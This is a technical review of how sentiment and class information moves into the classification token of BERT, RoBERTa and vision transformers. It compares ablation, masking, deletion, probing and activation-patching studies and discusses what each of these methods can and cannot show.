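| DeiT | average of the classification token and a second special token | falls to chance with the second token switched off |
| DINOv2 | classification token joined to the average of the image tokens | falls to chance with the average switched off |
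| CLIP | average of the image tokens | little effect, as at every other layer |

The drop to chance in four models confirms that the shuffling worked. CLIP is the exception because the version in this experiment did not use the classification token for its prediction. Shuffling could affect the output only indirectly, through image tokens that attend to the classification token, and the flat curve indicates that the prediction needed little of the information passed this way. Yet a probe on CLIP's last classification token classified images better than the model's own average of image tokens did, so the token contained class information even though the prediction did not depend on it.

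The author concludes that the networks never use the class information in early classification tokens. This is plausible for CLIP. For the other four models, the experiment supports only the weaker claim that later layers can do without the information. In an ordinary run, those layers may ignore the information, or they may use it and gather it again when it is missing. Shuffling produces a flat curve in both cases. A study of vision transformers that count objects, cited in the note, also found that the classification token is causally relevant only in late layers.

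Evidence from ordinary, unablated runs suggests a larger role for the early layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes small substitute networks that reconstruct each layer's output from features of that layer and the layers before it. For image patches, most of the reconstruction came from the layer's own features. For the final classification token, contributions came from layers throughout the model, and several early layers contributed at least as much as the last one.

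This is compatible with the late drop, since an early contribution can reach the final state and still be replaceable. The two measurements also differ in scope, because the reconstruction covers the token's entire vector, including parts that don't affect the class, while the shuffling experiment counts only changes in the predicted class.

A probing result suggests why overwriting the classification token has so little effect. In CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger vision encoder, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that probes in the middle layers predicted the class less accurately from the classification token than from ordinary image tokens. The classification token became the better predictor only in the final layers. If it carries less class information through most of the network, overwriting it there removes little that later layers can't get from the image tokens.

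### Attention in text encoders

For text encoders, much of the evidence about when the classification token collects information comes from attention weights. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran a pre-trained BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each up to 128 tokens long. They measured how broadly each head spreads its attention, using entropy:

H = −Σ a(0, j) log a(0, j), summed over all positions j

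The entropy of the classification token's attention is zero if the token attends to a single position and log n if it attends equally to all n positions. In most layers, its average entropy was close to the average for all tokens. In the last layer it was 3.89 nats, equivalent to attending equally to about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues attributed this breadth to BERT's next-sentence prediction task.

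Gao and Callan (2021) built on this analysis in *Condenser*. In their account, BERT's classification token "remains dormant in many middle layers", where it attends to the text much as any other token does and receives little attention from other tokens. It then gathers information broadly in the last layer. If a fine-tuned sentiment model worked this way, its ablation curve would stay nearly flat up to layer 11.

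"Dormant" is a strong word for this evidence, though, because a token with ordinary attention still receives values from other tokens in every layer, and the attention weights don't show whether those values contain sentiment information. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to RoBERTa, whose pretraining has no next-sentence task to encourage the classification token to attend broadly in the last layer.

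Gao and Callan tested their idea by changing the pretraining. Their model, Condenser, has BERT's 12 layers plus a temporary two-layer head, which predicts masked words from the word states after layer 6 and the classification token after layer 12. Anything layers 7 to 12 compute can reach this head only through the classification token, so training pushes the token to collect information in those layers. On a standard test of sentence similarity, after fine-tuning on only 500 pairs, the correlation with human ratings (on a scale up to 100) was 76.6 for Condenser and 68.6 for BERT. With the full training set, the scores were 85.6 and 82.5. The narrowing gap fits the idea that pretraining prepares BERT's classification token poorly and that fine-tuning can largely make up for it.

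They also compared the token's attention entropy at each layer before and after fine-tuning. It changed drastically in BERT but little in Condenser. They fine-tuned for document retrieval, so a fine-tuned sentiment classifier may have a different entropy profile. But the change in BERT is a good reason not to predict a fine-tuned model's ablation curve from a pre-trained model's attention.

Long reviews raise a further difficulty because different attention weights can produce exactly the same output from a head. Brunner and colleagues proved that this can happen when a text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have components. These vectors have 64 components in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. For an average IMDB review of 292 tokens, there are at least 227 independent ways to change a head's weights without changing its output. Most SST-2 sentences are short enough to avoid the problem.

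### Interventions on text encoders

The nearest thing to a sentiment sweep on a text encoder is DiffMask, the learned masking method of De Cao and colleagues. They applied it to a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Replacing 67.6% of the hidden states left performance intact: the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, went from 37.9% to 38.9%. (A score this low suggests that the model predicted finer grades of sentiment than positive and negative.)

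On average, the mask kept the states of the classification token and [SEP], BERT's end marker, through more layers than the states of any type of word. At the top of the network, it could drop almost all the word states. De Cao and colleagues inferred that these two tokens collect information from the sentence and keep doing so into layer 12.

DiffMask can assign high importance to a classification-token state whose loss would do no harm in a sweep, because the two methods remove different things. This would explain why DiffMask often keeps the classification token well before the last layers in the vision results. A sweep overwrites the classification token and leaves every word in place. DiffMask looks for the smallest set of states that preserves the output, and keeping one state that summarises the sentence makes a smaller set than keeping five separate words. Once the mask has removed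 those words, later layers can't gather information from them again, so the output depends on the summary.

The importance of [SEP], the end marker, suggests that the classification token could also re-gather everything from that one position, if [SEP] holds a summary of the sentence. Clark and colleagues doubted that it does, because heads at [SEP] directed more than 90% of their attention to [SEP] tokens and so could not be collecting much from the words. But they studied a pre-trained model, and fine-tuning may have changed how [SEP] is used. Overwriting the classification token and [SEP] together would test the idea. A much larger drop than from overwriting the classification token alone would mean that [SEP] served as a backup.

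Activation patching on a related task suggests that text encoders also compute important information in the word states first. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "The children are not holding flowers" follows from "The children are not holding plants", but without "not" the inference would go the other way. They considered 36 places where the model might store the relation between the two differing words, namely the states of those words and the classification token at each of 12 layers. Probes could reliably predict the final answer from every place except the classification token in layers 1 to 4.

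In a preliminary round of patching, one of the two words at layer 3 looked like the most promising place. About seven million swaps there changed the model's answers as predicted within several groups of sentence pairs, but the largest group contained only 98 of the dataset's 2,678 examples. No other place was tested exhaustively.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result on more complex sentences. The relation between two noun phrases best matched the hidden state of an adjective in the fourth layer. In both models, a word's hidden state early on contained an intermediate result that affected the answer, and the classification head could use that result only after later layers had moved it to the classification token.

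*MaxPoolBERT* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2025) gave BERT's classification token an additional round of attention over the final word states and trained the extra layer during fine-tuning. This did not improve accuracy on SST-2, which averaged 92.3% over three training runs, compared with 92.6% for ordinary BERT. The difference is well within sampling error. By layer 12, the classification token already seems to contain the information that the word states can provide for this task.

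Some layer-by-layer studies of sentiment models analyze hidden states without changing them. *llm hidden state for sentiment analysis* describes clustering the hidden states from every layer and head of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for sentiment to see whether they separate by sentiment. Such clusters can show that sentiment is decodable at a layer, but not what happens when the classification token loses that information.

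### Reading the curve

If the curve is flat from layer 0 to layer 9, the model can do without everything the classification token has collected by then. The token may still hold information, and the model may still use it in an ordinary run. Before interpreting the flat stretch, the experimenter should check that ablating the token at layer 12 does total damage, because a model that takes its prediction from other tokens, as CLIP did, also gives a flat curve. The margin should also be flat from layer 0 to layer 9.

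If the curve stays flat through layer 9 when the token is replaced with a constant, the other positions must already hold enough evidence at that layer for the remaining three layers to produce a label. The constant carries no information about the review, so any accuracy above chance must come from those positions. The later the flat stretch ends, the less processing can remain. A curve that is flat only up to layer 2 is weak evidence of this, since ten layers might be able to rebuild the sentiment almost from scratch.

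As in the additive example, the curve rises gradually when many layers each contribute something that later layers don't replace. The average curve can also rise gradually when each review loses its whole margin in a single step, if that step comes at different layers, such as layer 7 for some reviews and layer 11 for others. Plotting the curves of individual reviews, or grouping them by length, would reveal the steps. The replacement vector can also contribute to the slope if it resembles real states less as depth increases.

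An abrupt rise between layers 9 and 10 has a narrower interpretation: by the end of layer 10, the token holds something that layers 11 and 12 can't supply again. Layer 10 may have collected it for the first time. It may also be the last layer whose heads can read sentiment from the words, in which case earlier layers could have collected the same information and lost it without consequence. Skipping layer 10 helps to separate these cases, because it leaves the earlier collection in place. (In ModernBERT, an abrupt rise on long reviews could also reflect which layers attend to the whole text.)

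The damage can also peak at layer 5 and shrink by layer 8. This could not happen if every layer added evidence for the correct label and the contributions summed. A common explanation is that the replacement vector disturbs layer 6 more than layer 9 for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Repeating the sweep with a different replacement would show whether the peak persists.

Even a sharp rise that remains after every control shows only the layer at which the classification token comes to hold sentiment information the model can't replace, not that this layer computed it. The heads of layer 10 may only have moved a finished result from "loved" to position 0. An earlier layer could have produced that result in the word states, which overwriting position 0 doesn't change.

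## What ablating the word states shows

The classification token can get sentiment information only from the other positions, so the reverse experiment overwrites the hidden states at those positions and leaves the classification token's state unchanged. Doing this early in the network should ruin the prediction, because only the word states hold sentiment information at that point. Doing it later should do little harm, because the classification token's state already contains the information used for the prediction.

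If the experimenter replaces every word state after layer l with a constant, layers l+1 to 12 receive information about the review only through h(0, l), apart from the length of the text. After layer 0 that state is the same for every review, so accuracy must be 50%. After layer 12 the classifier no longer uses the word states, so replacing them can't change accuracy. Accuracy above chance at a layer in between shows that the classification token already holds evidence about sentiment, in a form the remaining layers can turn into a label.

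Poor accuracy is harder to interpret because the token may lack the evidence, or the later layers may fail to process that evidence when every word position contains an unfamiliar vector.

The overwrite has to include the end marker, [SEP]. According to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), the classification token, [CLS], in the last layer of fine-tuned BERT models attends most to [SEP] on most tasks. In a sentence pair that Brunner and colleagues traced through BERT, [SEP] collected context mainly from [CLS] and neighbouring tokens. An intact [SEP] could therefore still hold sentiment information after all the word states are overwritten.

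### Bracketing the handover

Erasing the classification token tests whether the words can still supply the evidence. Erasing the words tests whether the token can manage without them. The additive example with invented numbers, in which the layers add 4.6 to the margin in total, gives both curves:

| Overwritten after layer | Margin with the token erased | Accuracy | Margin with the words erased | Accuracy |
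|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 98.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 97.7% | 0.6 | 61.8% |
| 9 | 2.2 | 86.4% | 2.4 | 88.5% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 72.6% | 3.4 | 95.5% |
| 11 | 0.2 | 54.0% | 4.4 | 98.6% |
| 12 | 0 | 50.0% | 4.6 | 98.9% |

If a loss of up to two points counts as harmless, ablating the token's state is harmless up to layer 6, and ablating the word states is harmless from layer 11 on. Sentiment information therefore moves from the words to the token in layers 7 to 11, which add 3.8 of the 4.6 points of margin. A stricter tolerance would widen this range, so the experimenter should choose the tolerance before looking at the curves.

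In a real model the two harmless ranges can overlap. Suppose erasing the classification token is harmless up to layer 9 and erasing the words is harmless from layer 7. After layers 7, 8 and 9, either the token or the words alone are enough to classify the sentiment. The token therefore has enough evidence by layer 7, but an experimenter with only the classification-token curve would have placed the handover at layer 10 or later.

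The margins also measure the overlap. Let m be the ordinary margin, m_C(l) the margin left after erasing the classification token and m_W(l) the margin left after erasing the words:

R(l) = m_C(l) + m_W(l) − m

In the additive example, R is zero at every layer. If each erasure leaves 4.0 of the 4.6, R is 3.4, so the two sources can largely substitute for each other. A negative R means that the label depends on combining them, or that the replacement vectors themselves did damage.

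Erasing a word's state after layer 7 hides it from layers 8 to 12 together, so the bracket doesn't identify the layer that reads it. Value Zeroing, a method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero in a single layer and measures how much the other tokens' states change. The word keeps its own state, so later layers can still read it. The measured changes may have nothing to do with sentiment, but an experimenter could measure the margin instead.

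### Deleting one word at a time

The closest published experiments on text encoders remove only some of the word states. Goyal and colleagues designed PoWER-BERT to make BERT faster by deleting word states as the input moves up through the layers. Attention works with any number of positions, so a deleted state needs no replacement vector, but deletion does shift attention weight onto the remaining positions.

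To choose which states to discard, they scored each position j by the attention it receives:

Sig(j) = Σ a(i, j), summed over all positions i and all 12 heads

They then checked the score on SST-2. For a given layer, they deleted the state with the k-th highest score, left every other state in place and ran the remaining layers. They compared the new labels Y with the original labels X using mutual information, which measures how much one label reveals about the other:

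MI(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln[ P(x, y) / ( P(x) P(y) ) ], summed over the four pairs of labels

With two equally common labels, perfect agreement gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The measure falls quickly as labels change, to 0.64 if the deletion flips 1% of the labels, equally in both directions, and to 0.49 if it flips 5%.

Deleting a high-scoring state reduced the mutual information more than deleting a low-scoring one. Goyal and colleagues show results for layers 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the later layers, the mutual information came close to 0.69 after fewer ranks, so fewer states made a difference when deleted individually. This decline would be expected if information moves to the classification token, which PoWER-BERT never deletes, but it would also appear if the words came to hold copies of each other's information.

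Part of the result is less informative than it looks. Goyal and colleagues padded every sentence to 128 positions for this test, but SST-2 sentences are rarely longer than a few dozen tokens. Most of the 128 ranks must therefore have been padding, which could be deleted at any layer with little effect.

### Copies of the same information

Goyal and colleagues could also predict the SST-2 label from the final state at other positions, with an average drop in accuracy of 1.2 points. The standard deviation across positions was only 0.23 points, so it hardly mattered which position they used. They argue that this redundancy can't appear suddenly in the last layer and must build up gradually.

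The final states contain copies of the sentiment information at many positions, but the test doesn't show that these copies existed at layer 8. Every position uses the same weights, and in layer 12 every position can attend to the same sources, including the classification token. Layer 12 alone could therefore have written similar information to many positions at once.

Goyal and colleagues cite the growing similarity between states as evidence of the gradual build-up. They measured it on SST-2 as cosine similarity, or how closely two vectors point in the same direction. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (2022) reports that RoBERTa's final states are more than 90% similar on average.

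Word states can be highly similar without sharing content. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared words from the same sentence with words drawn at random from different contexts. In pre-trained BERT, even the random words generally became more similar with depth. After he subtracted this baseline, words from the same sentence became less similar in the upper layers, except at layer 12, though they stayed more similar than random words. A few components can also dominate the measure. In some layers of the 12-layer models in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), one of the 768 components supplied more than 80% of the average similarity. Fine-tuning for sentiment may change the pattern Ethayarajh found, but the rising curve on SST-2 needs the same baseline correction before it can count as evidence of copying.

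When several tokens hold copies of the sentiment information, deleting their states one at a time can hide their importance. Suppose that after layer 8 the states at "loved", "it" and the full stop each contain enough evidence for a positive label. Deleting any one of them doesn't change the label, so each appears unimportant, but deleting all three could flip it. Punctuation is a plausible place for a copy, since Tigges and colleagues found sentiment stored at commas in decoder models. Single deletions can also overstate the words' combined importance. In "not bad", removing either word may reverse the label, so each appears responsible for the whole prediction.

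The words of a long review already contain redundant evidence of its sentiment before the model processes them. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) deleted 11% of the tokens from IMDB reviews in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* and measured the probability that a fine-tuned BERT gave to the target class. Deleting random tokens lowered this probability by 0.011, while deleting the tokens that their method ranked highest lowered it by 0.229.

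To produce this ranking, they mixed noise into the hidden states after layer 9 and learned how much noise each component could take before the prediction suffered:

T = μX + (1 − μ)ε

Here X is the original state, ε is noise with the same mean and variance, and μ is a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each component. Of all the layers, tested on 1,000 IMDB reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most accurate rankings. The result for layers 8 and 9 suggests that, even in these late layers, sentiment evidence is still at the positions of the words that expressed it. This support is indirect, because the tests of the rankings deleted words from the input and did not change the intermediate states.

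PoWER-BERT's headline results show how much BERT can be trained to do without, not how much redundancy an ordinary model has. Accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.1% on SST-2 and from 93.5% to 92.5% on IMDB, but Goyal and colleagues had retrained the model with the deletions in place. During such training, a model can learn to move information out of a state before that state is deleted. Kim and Cho (2020), in *Length-Adaptive Transformer*, likewise kept SST-2 accuracy at 92.8% with 35% of the computation after training BERT with random deletions. On a question-answering dataset, accuracy dropped far more steeply without such training.

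### Learning which states can go

DiffMask, the learned mask of De Cao and colleagues, tests many states together and keeps the model's weights fixed. A small network reads each hidden state at layer l and sets its mask value z(i). Training adjusts this network and the baseline b(l) that replaces masked states to solve

minimise the number of states kept, subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ 0.5

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original output y and the masked output ŷ. The number of states kept is a whole number, which gradient descent can't minimise directly. During training, DiffMask therefore draws each mask value at random from a distribution that varies smoothly but often yields exactly zero. An exact zero matters because even a small positive value would let some of the original state through.

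The limit of 0.5 nats is fairly loose. If the model is almost certain of a label, that label's probability can fall to 61% before the divergence reaches 0.5. Replacing 67.6% of the states "without loss" therefore keeps the score but may considerably lower the model's confidence.

The model was also weak, with an F1 score of about 38%. DiffMask preserves the model's outputs whether they are right or wrong, so many of the states it kept must have supported wrong answers. The one-point rise after masking is not evidence of improvement, because with 1,101 validation sentences, an accuracy of 38% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the uncertainty of an F1 score is probably similar.

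When De Cao and colleagues masked input tokens, they found that the model needed adjectives and nouns but could do without [CLS] and [SEP]. When they masked hidden states instead, those two tokens mattered most. The evidence therefore enters through the words, and the model later needs it at the special tokens, as we would expect if the information moved from one to the other.

Clark and colleagues argued that heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply to the current word, which is an alternative to the idea that [SEP] summarises the sentence. For example, in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. In pre-trained BERT, more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], yet from layer 5 onwards, small changes in that attention barely affect the masked-word predictions.

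If [SEP] only absorbs unneeded attention, replacing its state could still harm the classifier's predictions, because attention heads would start collecting information from words they normally ignore. DiffMask would then count the state as important even if it held no sentiment. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the state with the [SEP] state from another review. This would largely preserve its role in absorbing attention but remove any summary of the original review.

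### Hindsight bias

De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of concluding that a model didn't use something because it can be removed without changing the answer. They demonstrate it with a small network that determines whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must be counting both digits. But a search for the smallest input that gives the same answer keeps only a single 8, because one 8 is more than no 1s. That result doesn't show how the network solved the original, longer problem.

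Similarly, deleting "thin" from the review "The plot is thin but I loved it" can leave the label positive, even though "thin" may have partly offset "loved" and lowered the model's margin.

DiffMask reduces this bias by training one masking network on the whole dataset. The network's only input is the states at that layer, so it has to learn a rule that works for many texts. In the digit task, it kept the 8s and 1s, which the model needed to count, and dropped the other digits.

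When De Cao and colleagues instead fitted a separate mask and baseline to each SST sentence, the method replaced every hidden state at every layer, because the baseline had come to encode the label. A baseline fitted to one positive review can encode "positive", so the later layers return the right label without any information from the text. A learned replacement vector is therefore safe only if many texts with different labels share it.

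Sharing the mask and baseline doesn't fully remove the bias. De Cao and colleagues conclude that the prediction doesn't use a state with a near-zero score. But if the classification token already holds a summary after layer 9, the mask can drop the state at "loved" even though layer 10 normally reads it again and strengthens the margin. The word-state sweep has the same limit. If erasing the word states after layer 9 does no harm, layers 10 to 12 don't need them but may still use them.

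### Magnet tokens

The tokens that Liu and colleagues zeroed in the experiment with the random-position control were ones they call magnets. A token is a magnet if the direction of its state predicts the lengths of the others. For each token, they computed its cosine similarity to every state in the text and fitted a straight line relating similarity to length. The token is an attracting magnet if states pointing the same way tend to be longer, and a repelling magnet if they tend to be shorter. The strength is R², the share of the variation in length that the line explains. (BERT's layer normalisation gives all states equal length before its learned scaling and shift, so these differences arise in that final step.)

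In the early layers, repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". At layer 10 of a sentiment model, strong attracting magnets included adjectives such as "stunning" and "exceptional". Besides the SST-2 model, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. In both models, they took the magnets with R² above 0.5 and zeroed the repelling ones in layers 1 to 3 and the attracting ones in layers 10 to 12.

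| Layer | Sentiment, random tokens zeroed | Sentiment, magnets zeroed | Tagging, random tokens zeroed | Tagging, magnets zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 83.8% | 80.8% | 78.5% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.8% | 85.8% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 76.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 12 | 90.4% | 69.6% | 92.9% | 90.2% |

Magnets in the early layers mattered far more for tagging than for sentiment. Zeroing them after layer 2 lowered the tagging score by 67 points more than zeroing random tokens did, compared with 3 points for sentiment. In the late layers, magnets mattered more for sentiment. After layer 11, the extra drop was 15 points for sentiment and zero for tagging. Liu and colleagues conclude that BERT handles syntax early and meaning late.

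The random columns are the closest thing here to ablating the word states layer by layer. For sentiment, zeroing random tokens did much less damage after layer 3 than after layer 1, as expected if the words matter less once other positions have taken up their information. But the number of tokens zeroed equals the number of strong magnets, which varies by layer, so the damage may have fallen partly because fewer tokens were zeroed.

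The paper gives the accuracy before ablation as 94.9% for sentiment and 91.5% for tagging. These figures are probably swapped, since the tagger scored 94.9% even with tokens supposedly zeroed. If so, random zeroing after layer 12 lowered the sentiment model's accuracy by about 1 point, not the 4.5 points implied by the printed figure.

The swap would also change how to interpret the late tagging results. All four scores for layers 10 and 11 would equal the untouched model's accuracy, as expected if the tagger had almost no strong attracting magnets to zero in those layers. The experiment would then provide little evidence about whether late word states matter for syntax.

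In the late sentiment results, as with the random control, the fall to 69.6% accuracy after layer 12 can't come from word states. Liu and colleagues treat special tokens as possible magnets, so they may often have zeroed the classification token. If they zeroed it in about half the sentences, and the model guessed right on half of those, accuracy would fall from 91.5% to roughly 70%. The damage also grew from layer 10 to layer 12, as it does when the classification token is erased. Damage from erasing words should shrink to zero over those layers.

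When the hidden states after layers 10 and 11 are ablated, some of the damage may still come from adjectives such as "stunning", which would mean that the last layers continue to draw sentiment from the words. Repeating the ablation with position 0 excluded would show how much of the damage comes from the words.

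## Why information can be readable at a layer before the model uses it

In the shuffling experiment on vision encoders, probes detected class information in the classification token at layers well before those where shuffling the token did much harm. Probes are small classifiers trained on hidden states to predict some property. They show what information a state contains but not whether the output depends on that state, which ablation tests.

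### How a probe is trained

To probe RoBERTa's classification token for sentiment, layer by layer:

1. Freeze the model, run a few thousand labelled reviews through it and store h(0, l) at every layer.
2. Pick a layer l and train a logistic regression to predict the labels from the stored states.
3. Measure its accuracy on reviews left out of the training.
4. Repeat with a new probe for every other layer, and plot accuracy against l.

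The probe computes

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(w · h(0, l) + b) ))

where w is a vector of 768 learned weights and b is a learned constant. It predicts "positive" whenever w · h(0, l) + b is above zero, so it works only if a flat boundary separates the positive reviews from the negative ones.

If a probe reaches 90% accuracy on balanced reviews, sentiment is decodable at that layer, but the layer may not have computed it. Okamoto and Sarti (2026) point out in *Encoded Early, Used Late* that residual connections carry a feature forward, so it stays readable even if nothing later uses it. Sentiment may also be present at a layer where accuracy is only 50%, since the boundary may be curved or the probe may have had too few examples.

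An experimenter can average the word states into one vector and probe that. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) did this for a pre-trained BERT in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, and in most layers the average worked at least as well as the classification token. They also calculated how much each token contributed to the probe's answer. For sentence length, the end marker and the full stop contributed most in the upper layers, and for verb tense, endings such as "-ed" contributed most. A property can therefore be concentrated at a few positions that a sweep of the classification token does not include.

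### Four combinations

Joshi and colleagues class a probe's result as an association and an ablation's result as the effect of an intervention, and argue that evidence of the first kind can't support claims of the second. A state can be decodable or not and causally used or not, which gives four combinations:

| Decodable | Causally used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sentiment in fine-tuned RoBERTa's classification token after layer 12, from which the head computes the label |
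| Yes | No | Nesting depth in a small transformer trained on bracket sequences |
| Barely | Yes | The total count in the state of a single object, in the middle layers of a vision encoder that counts |
| No | No | Sentiment in the classification token at layer 0, where the state is the same for every review |

The bracket example comes from Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences such as ([{}]), where depth is the number of brackets still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated at 0.67 with the true values, yet removing the directions the probe used did not lower the model's accuracy. Blocking a closing bracket's attention to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random attention link. The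 model may still make some use of depth, because when they intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found signs that depth helps direct this attention.

A probe can find a property even when the training task gave the model no use for it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent networks, an older type of text model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a network on the full dataset starting from random word vectors, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A fine-tuned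 RoBERTa also starts from pretraining, so it probably retains many properties that it never needed for predicting its sentiment labels.

### A transformer that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches in a single study of counting. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a vision encoder with the same number of layers, heads and components per state as RoBERTa-base, to count the objects in an image, from 1 to 10. Their 1,000 synthetic images showed black squares, each filling one image patch, and black rectangles, each filling three. The final model counted correctly in every training and test image.

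In Huang and Chang's main example, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. The model answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. They ran six activation-patching experiments on this pair, copying states from one image's run into the other's at each layer in turn, and measured the score for "2" minus the score for "1".

| State copied | Copied into | Change in the answer | Layers where it works |
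|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | one-object image | 1 to 2 | early |
| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | two-object image | 2 to 1 | early |
| Square | one-object image | 1 to 2 | middle |
| Square | two-object image | 2 to 1 | middle |
| Classification token | one-object image | 1 to 2 | final |
| Classification token | two-object image | 2 to 1 | final |

Copying the rectangle or the empty patches in the early layers amounts to adding or deleting an object. The results for the square are more surprising, because both images contain the same square in the same place. By the middle layers, the square's state must include information about the rest of the image.

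Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the count from one token at a time. The classification token's probe passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, where copying that token still had no effect on the answer. Copying an object patch, by contrast, could change the answer in the middle layers, where the patch's probe was still inaccurate, but not in the final layers, where the probe passed 90%.

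The pattern held across 20 image pairs. With more objects, copying object states moved the answer towards the source image's count but didn't always reach it. In one case, the source image had four objects and the receiving image had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's state raised the answer from 1 to 2, copying a square's state as well raised it to 3 at most, and adding a second square never produced 4. The object states seem to hold only a rough count, which fits the low probe accuracy.

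Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary interpretation, that attention explains both mismatches. In the middle layers, attention collects partial information about the count from the object patches. The classification token already contains a fairly accurate count, but attention keeps updating it, so a count copied in from another image doesn't last. By the final layers, the token's answer is fixed, and it no longer receives the count from the patches.

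For the classification token, this amounts to re-gathering. An experimenter could test it directly by copying in the other image's token at a middle layer, then blocking that token's attention to the patches in all later layers. If re-gathering had been correcting the count, the copied count should now reach the output. If the answer still doesn't change, the early count is probably in a form that the rest of the network can't use, even though a probe can.

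There is another possible explanation for the late object patches. By the final layers the background patches also contain the count, so replacing one object's state leaves many copies for the classification token to draw on. Replacing all the patches together would remove those copies, and two studies did this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a decoder that accepts images. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) swapped the states of all image tokens between 100 pairs of images with different numbers of dots. The swap strongly affected the answer before layer 15 and much less afterwards. Swapping the last token of the prompt, from which the model generates its answer, began to affect the answer at layer 15 and had its largest effect at layer 23. *Getting to the Point* (2026) fine-tuned the same model to count and also found that replacing all the image tokens no longer affected the answer in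 the final layers. So in this decoder, leftover copies among the image tokens do not explain why those tokens lose their influence.

Huang and Chang's evidence comes from one trained model and very simple images. Che and colleagues warn that on such images a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed anything. This is less of a problem here, because each probe received a single token and accuracy was low in the early layers. The small training set is a bigger concern, since the probes had only 750 images for states with 768 components. With more data, probes might have decoded the count from object patches at earlier layers, which would narrow the gap between the information in those patches and their effect on the model's output. The result for the classification token is more reliable because its probe succeeded.

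Okamoto and Sarti report a similar gap in Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer decoder. They had the model play both speakers in conversations about planning research and probed for its partner's expertise on a four-level scale. Probe accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 and fell to near chance, 25%, by layer 40. They then patched in the difference between two conversations and measured how far a probe's output at the last layer moved towards the other conversation. Patching at layer 8 moved the output 1% of the distance, compared with 86% for patching at layer 36.

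The early result resembles the result for the classification token in the counting study. The late result is weaker evidence about expertise, because adding the full difference between two states replaces one state with the other, which also carries over everything else that differs between the conversations.

### Probing and clustering text encoders

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*, probed the classification token of a pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning it. They generated short texts from templates, like "The city is dirty. My white cat is very cute." The label depends only on the sentiment word in the second sentence, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting a positive or negative word anywhere in the text.

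At layer 0, accuracy was 50% because the state was identical for every text. For layers 1 to 12, Marion and colleagues report only the average accuracy, which was 100% on the training texts and 95% on test texts with the same templates and sentiment words. The average fell to between 64% and 75% when they changed the sentiment words, the template or both.

No layer's accuracy can exceed 100%, so every layer, including the first, must have separated the training texts almost perfectly. The test average doesn't show where accuracy rose, since eleven layers at 99% and one at 50% would also average 95%. Accuracy dropped with new words and templates, which suggests that the probes relied partly on the training texts' vocabulary and sentence structure. Without an intervention, the experiment also can't show whether BERT uses any of this information.

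Phang and colleagues' very poor results with an unchanged RoBERTa are compatible with these scores, because natural texts are much harder than templates and RoBERTa's pretraining has no sentence-level task.

In *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a RoBERTa-base tuned for sentiment that classified tweets with 89.3% accuracy. They ran the 15,000 shortest and 15,000 longest tweets of its dataset through the model. They used three algorithms to divide the hidden states at each layer into two clusters without using the sentiment labels, then checked how well the clusters matched those labels.

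| Layer | Short tweets | Long tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 50–55% | 50–57% |
| 10 | 61–76% | 54–71% |
| 11 | 77–80% | 54–76% |
| 12 | 79–81% | 81–82% |

Agreement also depended on word frequency. For tweets made up of rarer words, it jumped from 53% to 82% starting at layer 9, while for tweets with common words it rose gradually from layer 7. Xue and colleagues also clustered the 12 heads of layer 11 separately on short tweets. Heads 4, 5 and 6 scored between 50% and 54%, and most of the others scored nearly 80%. They interpret this as redundancy, but a head that doesn't separate tweets by sentiment may still do something the prediction needs, and testing this requires removing the head.

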